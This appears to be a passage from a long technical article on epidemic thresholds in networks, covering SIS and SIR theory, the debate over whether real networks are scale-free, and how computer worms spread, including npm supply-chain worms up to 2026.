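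The eigenvalue formula still treats the infections of neighbouring nodes as independent. The true threshold can be higher than the formula's value, 1/Λ1, which Müller and Metz note is a rigorous lower limit. *Metastable Localization of Diseases in Complex Networks* (2016) gives an example without hubs. In its simulations of up to two billion nodes with six links each, the threshold is 0.2026, about a fifth above the formula's 1/6. A newly infected node usually has one neighbour that is already infected, the one that infected it, so it can pass the infection along only five of its links, and 1/5 is a much closer estimate.

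### A hub with 400 links

In a power-law network with γ = 4 and a smallest degree m of 3, the mean degree is 4.5 and the second moment is 27. Mean-field theory gives a threshold of 4.5/27, or about 0.167. The largest degree is about m × N^(1/3), so a network of 2.4 million nodes should have a hub with about 400 links. An SIS infection can begin to sustain itself around a hub with k links at a spreading rate of about 1/√k, which is 0.05 for this hub and less than a third of the mean-field threshold.

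Castellano and Pastor-Satorras solved the equations for a star. In their solution for λ = 0.1, the hub is infected 73 per cent of the time, and 7 per cent of its neighbours are infected on average.

The infection does not become long-lived as soon as λ passes 0.05, however. Huang and Durrett (2018), in *The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees*, showed that if λ is a fixed multiple of 1/√k, the survival time on a star grows only as the logarithm of k. It becomes very long only when λ²k is large. Cota, Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks*, use the approximation

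survival time ≈ 2exp(λ²k)

in units of the average infectious period. For the hub with 400 links, this gives about 5 periods at λ = 0.05, 110 at 0.1 and 16,000 at 0.15. The approximation is for small λ, so the last figure is the least reliable, but the steep rise is clear.

### The proof of a zero threshold

An infection around one hub always dies out eventually, but it can last much longer if several hubs keep infecting one another. In *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions have critical value 0*, Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) proved that this happens in large networks. Mathematicians call the SIS model the "contact process".

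Their theorem covers random networks with γ above 3 in which every node has at least three links. If all nodes start out infected, then however small λ is, the infected share stays above some positive value for at least exp(N^(1−δ)) infectious periods, for any δ > 0. The probability of this approaches 1 as the network grows. The SIS threshold is therefore zero in the infinite limit, even though the second moment is finite. Berger and co-workers had already proved in 2005 that the threshold is zero for a family of growing networks similar to the Barabási–Albert network.

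Chatterjee and Durrett call a hub of degree k "hot" if at least λk/4 of its neighbours are infected, and "lit" if at least λk/10 are. A hot hub very probably stays lit for a time that grows exponentially with its degree. During that time it has many chances to make another hub hot, and there is always one nearby because the longest distance between two nodes grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes. The number of lit hubs behaves like a random walk with a strong upward drift, so most of them stay lit.

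*Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees* (Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues, 2019) showed exactly which random networks have a threshold. If the share of nodes with degree k falls at least exponentially as k increases, a weak enough infection dies out in a time roughly proportional to N. If the share falls more slowly, every infection can survive for a time exponential in N. Random networks with Poisson degrees therefore have a threshold, because the Poisson distribution falls faster than exponentially. This corrects Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, who had concluded from the eigenvalue formula that the threshold also vanishes in these networks, because their largest degree slowly increases with N.

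Weak infections can be rare even when the threshold is zero. Huang and Durrett cite a proof that for γ above 3, prevalence falls slightly faster than λ to the power 2γ − 3 as λ approaches 0. When γ = 4, the exponent is 5, so halving a small λ reduces prevalence by a factor of more than 32.

### Localization and distant hubs

At λ = 0.1, the solution for the star has about 28 infected nodes, including the hub. In the network of 2.4 million nodes, that is about one node in 85,000. Physicists call an infection localized if it survives around a few hubs without reaching a lasting share of the whole network.

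The eigenvector of Λ1 shows where this can happen. In the eigenvalue theory, a node's chance of infection just above 1/Λ1 is proportional to its entry in this vector. If a single hub determines Λ1, nearly all the vector's weight lies on the hub and its neighbours. Goltsev and co-workers concluded that 1/Λ1 then marks only the start of local activity, and that the true epidemic threshold is higher. Lee and co-workers argued that hubs could keep an infection going only if they were directly linked, so the threshold would remain positive for γ above 3.

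Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, replied that hubs do not need direct links. An infection that lasts long enough around one hub will eventually reach another through a chain of ordinary nodes. They estimated the rate at which this happens as

λ × (λ/(1 + λ))^(d−1)

where d is the number of links between the hubs. The estimate is deliberately cautious, because it assumes a single chain of nodes with two links each.

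Their distance formula puts two hubs with 400 links each about 3.6 links apart in the network of 2.4 million nodes. The table compares how long an infection survives around one hub with how long it takes to reach the other, both measured in infectious periods.

| λ | Survival around one hub | Time to reach the other hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 56,000 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 5,200 |
| 0.15 | 16,000 | 1,400 |

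The two times are equal when λ is about 0.13. By this rough estimate, hubs can sustain a network-wide infection below the mean-field threshold of 0.167, but not at rates close to 0.05.

In a network with a thousand times as many nodes, the largest hubs have about 4,000 links. At λ = 0.1, the time the infection takes to reach another such hub rises to about 160,000 periods, but the time it survives around a hub rises to more than 10^17 periods. Survival time grows exponentially with the hubs' degree, while the time to reach another hub grows only as a power of N. The threshold therefore vanishes as N goes to infinity, although it may be well above 1/Λ1 in a network of a few million nodes.

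Boguñá and colleagues also ran simulations with γ = 3.5 and γ = 4. They started each outbreak at the largest hub and counted it as endemic once it had reached half the nodes. The thresholds fell as the networks grew and agreed well with their theory.

Lee and co-workers' *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"* (2013) objected that the equations allowed activity only at nodes with more than ln N links. These nodes and their neighbours make up a shrinking share of the network as it grows. The *Reply to Lee et al.* (2014) accepted this about the simplified equations, but pointed out that the chains between hubs consist of real nodes, which must be infected to pass the infection on. Chatterjee and Durrett's theorem supports the reply, because it guarantees that a positive share of all nodes is infected.

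The objection is still useful for finite networks. Cai, Wu and Holme (2021) explain in *Multistage onset of epidemics in heterogeneous networks* why fluctuations in prevalence can peak at several values of λ instead of one. A hub can sustain the infection for a long time below the global threshold, so the epidemic begins in stages.

### Why immunity restores the threshold

In the SIR model, a hub can infect many neighbours, but they cannot reinfect it after it has recovered. At λ = 0.1, the hub with 400 links infects about 36 neighbours. Each of them has five other links on average and transmits along each with probability 0.1/1.1, so each neighbour causes an average of 0.45 new infections. The chains die out after about 67 infections in total.

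A large SIR outbreak therefore still requires the transmission probability T to exceed ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). With γ = 4 and m = 3, this threshold is 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.25. The threshold stays positive in an infinite network for any γ above 3, because ⟨k²⟩ is finite.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras confirmed the difference in simulations with γ = 4.5. For three network sizes, the eigenvalue formula gave SIR thresholds of 0.057, 0.080 and 0.112. Mean-field theory gave 0.31 for all three, which fitted the simulated outbreaks much better. The simulations contradicted a claim by Prakash and co-workers that the eigenvalue formula holds for every epidemic model.

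The benefit of protecting hubs differs just as much between the SIS and SIR models. About 64 of the 2.4 million nodes have more than 100 links. Protecting them raises 1/√kmax from 0.05 to 0.1, so an SIS infection needs twice the spreading rate to sustain itself around a hub. These nodes account for only about 3 per cent of the second moment, so protecting them lowers R0 in the SIR model by less than 4 per cent.

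### Contacts that change

Hub reinfection also depends on the hub keeping its neighbours. In *The spread of infections on evolving scale-free networks* (Jacob and Mörters, 2015), each node replaces all its links at random times, roughly as a person does by moving to another town, but keeps its tendency to have many or few links.

An infected hub of degree k has about λk infected neighbours. After it recovers, they reinfect it at a combined rate of about λ²k, so it stays healthy for only about 1/(λ²k) of an infectious period. If the hub replaces its links about once per infectious period, it has a roughly 1/(λ²k) chance of replacing them during this gap and escaping reinfection. The cycle of recovery and reinfection therefore repeats about λ²k times. With 400 links and λ = 0.1, the cycle lasts about 4 infectious periods, compared with 110 on a fixed network.

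During this time the hub infects about λk nodes per period, or λ³k² in all. Averaging over the nodes that a random link leads to gives

λ³⟨k³⟩/⟨k⟩

new infections. A weak infection dies out if this number is below 1, which is possible in an infinite network only if the third moment ⟨k³⟩ is finite. That requires γ above 4. Jacob and Mörters proved that the threshold is positive for γ above 4 and zero for γ below 4.

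When contacts change over time, the cycle of reinfection ends sooner, but an infected hub also gains new neighbours to infect. Changing contacts therefore do not simply restore the mean-field result, in which the threshold becomes positive above γ = 3. According to Jacob and Mörters, replacing links one at a time would give qualitatively the same result as a fixed network.

The rate at which links change can also depend on the strength of the nodes they join. Jacob, Linker and Mörters modelled this in *The contact process on dynamical scale-free networks* (2022) and found that the rate of change, γ and the type of network together determine whether extinction is fast or slow. Their *Metastability of the contact process on slowly evolving scale-free networks* (2024) identifies a further regime of ultra-fast extinction when nodes replace their links at rates that depend on the nodes' strength.

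Mean-field theory becomes exact when contacts change much faster than nodes recover. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras considered this the more realistic case for human disease and called the zero threshold on fixed networks "of limited interest" to epidemiology. Their judgment seems fair for brief encounters, but less so for an infection that passes repeatedly between long-term partners or permanently connected computers.

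### Small changes to the rules

Cota and colleagues tested how much the zero threshold depends on the rules of infection. In one variant of the SIS model, a susceptible node becomes infected at rate λ if it has any infected neighbours, however many there are. In another, an infected node infects all its susceptible neighbours at once, at rate λ. Mean-field theory and the eigenvalue theory each predict the same threshold for both variants as for the standard model.

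In the simulations, however, survival times on stars increased very slowly with the hub's degree instead of exponentially. With γ = 3.5, both variants had a positive threshold close to the mean-field value, while the threshold of the standard model kept falling as the network grew. With γ = 2.25, all three models had nearly the same threshold. In those networks the best-connected nodes form a dense core and infect one another directly, so the infection does not depend on isolated hubs.

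The founding papers on network epidemics used a version of the rule that ignores the number of infected neighbours, so their simulations largely suppressed the reinfection of hubs. Agreement between those simulations and mean-field theory is therefore weak evidence that the theory describes the standard SIS model.

Temporary immunity after recovery has a similar effect. Cota and colleagues cite earlier work in which it makes the threshold positive for γ above 3, because many of a hub's neighbours can recover before they can reinfect it. If links run one way, a hub's neighbours cannot reinfect it unless other routes lead back to the hub.

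A limit on contact capacity removes the advantage of hubs more directly. In another variant, which physicists call the "contact process", an infected node contacts one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, at a rate λ that does not depend on its degree. Hubs still catch the infection more often, but while infected they make no more transmission attempts than other nodes. Each infected node makes λ attempts on average before it recovers, so in mean-field theory R0 is λ and the threshold is λ = 1 for any degree distribution. A person with a thousand acquaintances who meets only a few of them each week is closer to this model than to the standard one.

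The death of infected hubs does not always restore a threshold. Demirel and Gross (2012), in *Absence of epidemic thresholds in a growing adaptive network*, simulated a fatal infection in a growing network where new nodes prefer to link to well-connected ones. The infection removed so many hubs that the degree distribution became exponential, with a finite variance, but there was still no threshold in the limit of infinite network size. A weaker infection kills fewer hubs, so the number of links per node becomes more unequal until the infection can persist.

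### Intermittent isolation

Moraes and Ferreira (2026), in *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction*, compared two ways of halving contact on a fixed network. In one, each link was switched off half the time; in the other, each node was isolated from all its neighbours half the time. The schedule did not depend on who was infected.

Switching links on and off raised the threshold by about as much as permanently removing half of them. Temporarily isolating nodes worked much better. In a network of 100,000 nodes with γ = 2.75, it raised the SIS threshold by up to about 220 per cent. The resulting threshold was 60 per cent higher than after permanently removing half the nodes. Isolation works better because an isolated node continues to recover but cannot transmit. An infected node isolated for one average infectious period has a 63 per cent chance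 of recovering before it returns. Short, regular periods of isolation worked better than long, irregular ones over the range tested.

Isolation also disrupted the cycle of reinfection between a hub and its neighbours. On stars whose hub had more than about 1,000 neighbours, survival times grew much more slowly than without isolation. In networks with γ = 3.5, the separate burst of activity around the largest hub disappeared. But with γ = 2.25, the threshold still approached zero as the network grew, because the dense core kept the infection going. Moraes and Ferreira conjecture that intermittent isolation might give infinite networks with γ above 3 a positive threshold.

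This programme would not require anyone to identify the hubs, but everyone would have to spend half their time in isolation. The simulations do not test whether isolating only the hubs would achieve most of the same benefit.

### Which formula to use

The table gives thresholds for random networks. Except where it says otherwise, they are values of λ and links work in both directions.

| Process | Threshold | In an infinite power-law network |
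|---|---|---|
| SIR, fixed links | T = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) | Zero for γ up to 3 |
| SIS, fixed links | At least 1/Λ1 | Zero for every γ |
| SIS, nodes replace all their links about as often as they recover | Roughly where λ³⟨k³⟩/⟨k⟩ = 1 | Zero for γ below 4 |
| SIS, links change much faster than nodes recover | ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ | Zero for γ up to 3 |
| SIS with temporary immunity, fixed links | Roughly ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ | Zero for γ up to 3 |
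| One neighbour contacted at a time | About 1, as a rate per node | Positive for every γ |
| One-way links | T = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in k_out⟩ | Depends on whether the same nodes have many links in and out |

If a complete map of a fixed network is available, calculating Λ1 directly is better than estimating γ. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (2017) approximates Λ1 by the larger of √kmax and the average degree in the network's innermost core, which improved predictions of SIS thresholds on real networks. If the eigenvector for Λ1 is spread over a dense core, 1/Λ1 is probably a good estimate of the epidemic threshold. If it is concentrated on one hub and its neighbours, the infection may survive there for a while at rates just above 1/Λ1, but a lasting epidemic probably requires a higher rate.

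## Are real networks scale-free, and does it matter?

Several of the thresholds derived so far fall to zero only if degrees follow a power law without limit. Real networks are finite, so researchers have to infer the shape of the degree distribution from a limited number of nodes. They have disagreed for more than twenty years about how often that shape is a power law.

### Fitting and testing a power law

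Researchers used to plot the degree distribution on logarithmic axes and call it a power law if the points looked close enough to a straight line, as Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere*. A power law P(k) = Ck^(−γ) does give a straight line on these axes, with a slope of −γ, because ln P(k) = ln C − γ ln k.

Other distributions can look almost as straight. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On the same plot, its slope steepens by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in degree. If σ is 2, a slope of −2 at 50 links becomes −2.6 at 500. This change is hard to see because few nodes have that many links. In a power-law tail of 50 nodes with γ = 2.5, for example, only one or two would have more than ten times the tail's smallest degree.

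Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that fitting a straight line to the points can give a badly wrong exponent, and that even a correct exponent does not show whether the data follow a power law. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* reports similar errors in an experiment with computer-generated random numbers.

The method that Clauset and colleagues proposed starts by choosing a minimum degree, kmin, and ignoring all nodes below it. It then finds the γ that makes the remaining degrees most probable. If degrees could take any value, not just whole numbers, this would be

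γ = 1 + 1/(average of ln(k/kmin))

For five nodes with 12, 15, 20, 40 and 100 links and a kmin of 10, the average of ln(k/kmin) is 0.99, where k is a node's number of links, which gives a γ of about 2.0. The method tries every possible kmin and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions.

Fitting a power law always produces an exponent, even for data that are nothing like a power law. The next step is to draw many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measure how far each lies from its own fit. If fewer than 10 per cent lie at least as far from their fits as the real data do from theirs, the test rejects the power law. The last step is to check whether another distribution, such as the log-normal, makes the same degrees more probable.

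### How many networks pass

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied these tests to 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Many data sets yield more than one list of degrees. For example, a network with one-way links has separate lists for incoming links, outgoing links and both together. Broido and Clauset tested 3,662 lists and sorted the data sets into overlapping categories.

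| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No alternative fits better than a power law, in at least half of the lists | 46% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject a power law, in at least half of the lists | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with γ between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | As Strong, in nearly all of the lists | 4% |
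| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of the data sets and worse in 12 per cent. In the rest, neither fitted clearly better. No social network was classed as Strong, compared with 28 per cent of technological networks.

The choice of data sets affects these percentages. More than a quarter of the data sets were maps of growing fungi and slime moulds, which nobody would expect to have hubs, and all of them failed. Without them, the Strong share rises from 10 to 13 per cent. If a single list is enough to qualify a data set, 18 per cent reach the top category. Power laws with γ between 2 and 3 are uncommon in both cases.

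A more serious objection is that the test requires an exact power law above kmin, while even the Barabási–Albert network only approaches one at high degrees. In a large enough network, the test can reject a power law over a deviation that makes no practical difference.

### A looser definition

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, responded to the preprint of Broido and Clauset's paper with a more generous definition. They call a distribution a power law if the share of nodes with more than k links is

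ℓ(k) × k^(−(γ − 1))

where ℓ(k) may vary, but so slowly that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for any fixed t as k grows. The logarithm of k qualifies, for instance. They estimated γ in three ways for 115 networks of at least 1,000 nodes, and counted a list of degrees as a power law if all three estimates were below 5.

By this standard, 49 per cent of the 35 undirected networks followed a power law. In 29 per cent, all three estimates of γ were below 3, which would make the second moment infinite in an infinite network. Of the 49 networks with one-way links, 45 per cent met this stricter condition for incoming or outgoing links, but only 6 per cent met it for both. The 6 per cent figure matters more for epidemics, because hubs in a one-way network lower the threshold only if they both receive and send.

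Voitalov and colleagues admit that the limit of 5 is arbitrary. Their definition also does not constrain degrees below any given size, however large, so no statistical test on a finite network can confirm or reject it. They accept this limitation and recommend checking whether several estimates agree, but it is a drawback for someone trying to stop an infection, because the spread depends on the degrees that the network actually has.

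The debate remains unresolved. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compared networks with smaller random samples of their own nodes and found that many changed with size as expected of scale-free networks. Smith, Kim and Walker (2021), in *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, used Broido and Clauset's methods and supported their conclusion.

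The most recent paper, *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026), suggests that many of the estimates are fragile. Wang refitted 3,440 of Broido and Clauset's lists. In 9.9 per cent of them, the estimated γ fell above or below 3 depending on how many of the nodes with exactly the minimum degree were counted. For one co-authorship network of physicists, the estimate was 4.0 or 7.0 depending on how many nodes the search allowed in the tail.

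### Three layers of the Internet

The Internet was an early example of a scale-free network, but the word covers several networks with different nodes and links.

| Layer | Node | Link | Main limit on a node's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | A device that forwards data | A physical connection | Capacity and the cost of cables |
| Provider | An autonomous system | A business relationship | Commercial agreements |
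| Web | A page | A hyperlink | Almost none |

The evidence for a power law is fairly good at the provider layer. Broido and Clauset put about half of the provider maps from CAIDA, an Internet measurement centre, in their Strong category. Wang's fit to one such map gives a γ of 2.1, though it uses only the 213 best-connected of 26,475 providers. On the web, Voitalov and colleagues found a γ below 3 for incoming links to pages at Stanford University. At the router layer, the distribution is broad but bends away from a straight line, according to *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks*.

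Router maps also contain more errors. Most rely on traceroute, a diagnostic tool that lists the addresses a packet passes on its way to a destination. Willinger and Roughan, in *Internet Topology Research Redux*, trace the claim that the number of connections per router follows a power law to traceroutes from 1995, whose collectors had warned of two problems. A router has a separate address for each of its connections, so it can appear on the map as several routers. Traceroute also does not detect some of the switching equipment between routers, so routers on opposite sides of that equipment seem directly linked, and a router with a few cables can look like a hub.

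A third error arises from tracing routes from too few places. The routes from one computer form a tree, which includes most links of nearby routers but misses many links between distant ones. Clauset and Moore, in *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions*, calculated that in a random network with mean degree c, the observed share of nodes with k links falls as 1/k up to a k of about c, although the true degrees cluster around the mean. Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues, in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, showed that a false power law can appear even if all nodes have the same degree.

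Sampling bias in traceroute maps hides links but never adds any, so it cannot explain why a router appears to have 1,000 links unless routers typically have about that many. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) notes that some researchers consider the bias small enough to ignore when many computers trace the routes, at least for telling whether a network has hubs. Estimating the power-law exponent γ is harder. *Why Mapping the Internet is Hard* finds that the accuracy of traceroute maps depends heavily on the number of nodes with few links, even if the network really has a power-law tail.

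### Hubs at the edge

Even a correct list of degrees does not show where in the network the hubs are. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) built several small networks from the same list of degrees, which followed a power law. In one, the hubs were linked to each other in the middle. Another followed the design of Abilene, an American academic network that published exact details of its equipment. Its core routers had few links each, and its high-degree routers were at the edge, where they collected traffic from many users.

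Engineers have good reasons to prefer the second design. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can serve many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so it makes sense to combine users' traffic locally before sending it across the country. With the same limits on routers, the second network carried over 100 times as much traffic as the first. Removing one of its high-degree routers cut off only the users attached to it.

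Doyle and colleagues conclude that the physical Internet has no central hubs whose loss would break it apart. They analyzed a toy network, but they report that other academic and commercial networks have the same design. Willinger and Roughan reject hubs as a general feature, though they acknowledge exceptions. The removal experiment by Albert, Jeong and Barabási used a map of providers, so this argument does not refute it, but the breakup of that map is weak evidence about cables and routers.

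The position of hubs also affects epidemics. The hub-centred and engineered networks have the same ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, but this ratio predicts the threshold only if nodes link at random. In the SIR model, an infection that reaches a hub at the edge of the network can infect many users, but it can't spread further because they have no other links. The formula therefore underestimates the threshold for such a network, as it did for the provider map that Eguíluz and Klemm tested.

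### Two lists with the same mean

In networks that link at random, the mean-field threshold depends on the nodes' actual degrees, whether or not they follow a power law. Here are two made-up networks of 1,000 nodes.

| | Even network | Skewed network |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 500 nodes with 5 links, 500 with 7 | 600 nodes with 2 links, 300 with 6, 80 with 20, 20 with 70 |
| Mean degree ⟨k⟩ | 6 | 6 |
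| Second moment ⟨k²⟩ | 37 | 143 |
| Threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ | 0.162 | 0.042 |
| R0 at λ = 0.1 | 0.62 | 2.4 |

Nobody in the skewed network has more than 70 links, yet its threshold is about a quarter of the even network's. An infection with λ = 0.1 spreads in the skewed network but dies out in the even one.

A log-normal distribution, which often fitted better than a power law in Broido and Clauset's tests, can lower the threshold even more. Its second moment is ⟨k⟩² × exp(σ²), so

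λc = 1/(⟨k⟩ × exp(σ²))

A log-normal network with a mean degree of 6 and σ = 1.5 has an epidemic threshold of 0.018, about a tenth of the value for equal degrees. Evidence that a network is log-normal therefore does not show that its hubs are harmless. Broido and Clauset themselves say that scale-free models can be useful for locating an epidemic threshold when the real distribution is merely heavy-tailed.

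### What survives without a power law

Protecting hubs still requires immunizing far fewer nodes than random immunization does. At λ = 0.1, random immunization of the skewed network must reach 58 per cent of the nodes, while protecting 17 of the 20 best-connected nodes is enough. At λ = 0.25, random immunization must reach 83 per cent and targeted immunization about 7 per cent. Earlier simulations showed that mean-field estimates like these are too low for targeted immunization, but the difference is large enough to allow for that. Asking people to name a contact also still works, because a random link leads to one of the 70-link nodes 23 per cent of the time, although they are only 2 per cent of the network.

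The claim that an infection can persist at any spreading rate holds only for infinite networks, as Holme points out, so it does not apply to real ones, which are finite. For an SIS infection on fixed links, the claim requires degrees that can grow without limit, but not a power law. If no node has more than kmax links, the SIS threshold is at least 1/kmax, however the nodes are linked. In the skewed network, an infection with λ below 1/70, or about 0.014, always dies out quickly.

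Random immunization also does not have to reach everyone, and the threshold need not keep falling as a network grows. If γ is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² should grow with network size. Broido and Clauset found little sign of this growth, but they compared different networks of different sizes, which gives weaker evidence than following one network as it grows.

Finding the best-connected nodes is more useful to a health service or a network operator than estimating γ. If a survey of the skewed network missed half of the 70-link nodes, the estimated threshold would be 0.056 instead of 0.042. An infection with λ = 0.05 would then seem unable to spread, although it could.

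## Which computer networks have hubs that matter, 2001 to 2026

Maps of the Internet show cables and business relationships between providers, but a computer worm can spread without regard to either. Its network consists of the computers or accounts it can reach from each one it infects, which depends on how its author designed it to spread. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that viruses and worms spread on scale-free networks. But Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004), in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, compared examples of four networks that viruses and worms had used and found no power law in any of them. They use "virus" for a program that needs a user's help to spread, such as opening an attachment, and "worm" for one that spreads unaided.

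### Worms that try random addresses

Code Red, a worm of July 2001, sent probes to random Internet addresses in search of web servers with a particular flaw. There were about 360,000 such servers among 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses, so one probe in 12,000 found one. At six probes a second, an infected server initially causes

6 × 3,600 × 360,000/2^32 ≈ 1.8

new infections an hour, or one every 33 minutes. The worm dies out only if administrators remove it from the average server faster than that. If they take a day, R0 is about 43, and they would have to patch 98 per cent of the vulnerable servers in advance to prevent an epidemic. If nobody removes the worm, the number of infected servers doubles every 23 minutes at first, and the worm reaches half of all vulnerable servers in about seven hours.

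Every address is equally likely to receive a probe, so no server is a hub. Servers with fast connections may send more probes, but they are no more likely to receive them. As in one-way trade, this difference in sending does not lower the threshold. Patching the fast servers first would still help in proportion to the probes they send. If 1 per cent of the servers sent half of all probes, for example, patching them would halve R0 to about 22, still far above the threshold.

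Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers in January 2003, also spread by trying addresses. Firewalls stop some computers from reaching others, but Balthrop and colleagues expect that almost every computer within a company can reach every other.

### Shared accounts and e-mail

Nimda, another 2001 worm, tried random addresses but could also copy itself between computers that shared an administrator account. Balthrop and colleagues studied this second route at a large corporation with 382 computers and 518 users. They linked two computers if any user had administrator rights on both. The computers fell into four groups by number of links, and most had so many links that protecting the best-connected ones would have been useless.

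The hubs in this network are accounts rather than computers. An account with rights on 100 computers links each one to the other 99, creating 4,950 links in total, and no computer has more of these links than another. Withdrawing the account's rights would remove all of these links without the need to protect each computer individually.

Some e-mail viruses, such as ILoveYou, sent themselves to the addresses in a victim's address book. Others, such as Klez, spread between people who had recently exchanged messages. Balthrop and colleagues used address books from a large university and four months of messages from a large corporate department. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop had analysed the address books in 2002.

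| Network | Two nodes are linked if | Number of links per node | Best-connected nodes to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | One can contact the other | The same for all | Targeting does not work |
| Administrator accounts | A user administers both | Four distinct groups | Targeting does not work |
| Address books | One has the other's address | Moderately unequal | About 10% |
| E-mail traffic | They recently exchanged messages | Moderately unequal | About 87% |

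Balthrop and colleagues thought that even 10 per cent was probably too much for a targeted programme. This is debatable, since a university that runs its own mail system could protect a tenth of its accounts, though nobody could organize this worldwide. The figures appear to be for a virus that crosses every link. If most recipients deleted the message, protecting fewer accounts would be enough.

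Other researchers were more optimistic about protecting e-mail hubs. Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, found a scale-free network and recommended monitoring its best-connected addresses more strictly. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes simulations that took into account how often people check their e-mail and how likely they are to open attachments. Viruses spread faster on scale-free networks than on random ones, and immunization was more effective. These simulations show the effect of hubs, but an organization would have to check its own records to find out whether its e-mail network has any. The department in the table had little to gain from targeting, even though some of its members had many more contacts than others.

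### Limiting new connections

Balthrop and colleagues also objected that a virus writer can change the network a virus spreads over. If protecting hubs stopped viruses that use address books, a new virus could look for addresses elsewhere on the computer. They wanted a defence that works on any network, and proposed throttling, which limits how many new connections a computer can make in a given time.

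Nimda tried to infect about 400 new machines a second, while a computer in normal use connects to about one new web server a second or fewer. Limiting each computer to one new machine a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400 and hardly affect ordinary users. An infection that took a day to spread would then take more than a year, leaving time to write and install patches.

The full benefit requires nearly every computer to have the limit. If 90 per cent have it, the other 10 per cent still send 400 probes a second each, so infected machines average about 41 and the worm is only about ten times slower. If 99 per cent have it, the worm is 80 times slower.

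Throttling is also less effective against a worm that is already slow. A limit of one probe a second would slow Code Red by a factor of six, so it would reach half of the vulnerable servers in 42 hours instead of seven. R0 would still be about 7 if administrators took a day to clean each server. An e-mail virus that sends a few messages an hour might not reach the limit. Balthrop and colleagues acknowledge that throttling depends on a clear difference between normal traffic and the worm's, and that it slows an epidemic without eliminating it.

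### Packages and their maintainers

Software registries have much clearer hubs. The largest is npm, which belongs to GitHub and distributes packages of reusable JavaScript code. Most packages depend on others, so when someone installs a package, npm automatically installs everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Each package has one or more maintainers, whose accounts can publish new versions.

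Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, analysed the 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers that npm had in April 2018. The average package depended directly on 2.8 others, but it relied on about 80 packages and 40 maintainers when indirect dependencies were included. The five most influential packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20 to 25 per cent of the registry. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages had risen from 59 in 2015 to 391, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of npm.

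Zimmermann and colleagues report that the average package reaches about 230 others and relies on 80. These averages should be equal, because every dependency counts once toward each, so the figure of 230 needs caution.

By one estimate, vetting about 140 maintainers, or 0.07 per cent of the total, would halve the risk from compromised accounts. Vetting the code of the 300 most influential packages would halve the number of unvetted packages that an average package relies on, and vetting 1,500 would cut it to a tenth. Vetting code would be a lot of work, because a single new release of each of the top 400 packages changes more than 100,000 lines in total.

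These estimates measure exposure to malicious code, not whether the code can keep spreading by itself. Many popular packages can infect the many packages that depend on them, but they depend on few others or none, so little can infect them through their dependencies. A worm can still reach them if it can take over the accounts of maintainers who install an infected package, because it can then infect the packages they maintain.

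A rough threshold can be estimated by treating each maintainer as a node and assuming that each installs one average package, and so relies on about 40 other maintainers. Because every link has two ends, a compromised account also exposes 40 maintainers on average, although most accounts expose hardly anyone and a few expose tens of thousands. If well-connected maintainers are as easy to infect as others, the worm can keep spreading when more than one exposure in 40 compromises another account. The real threshold could be quite different. Maintainers install many packages, which lowers it, but they are only at risk if they install an infected version before npm removes it, which raises it. The people behind popular packages may also be harder to infect than average, because those packages rely on only about 20 maintainers.

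### Self-spreading packages since September 2025

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in this way. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. A week later CISA reported more than 500, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day, reported just over 180. The higher figure seems more reliable, since heise online's *After major npm attack* reports that GitHub removed over 500 compromised packages.

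Several related worms followed in 2026. The table's counts for May and June come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its counts for August come from Microsoft.

| Start | Where it began | Packages infected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A package called @ctrl/tinycolor | More than 500 |
| 11 May 2026 | The TanStack family of packages | 169 by the end of the day |
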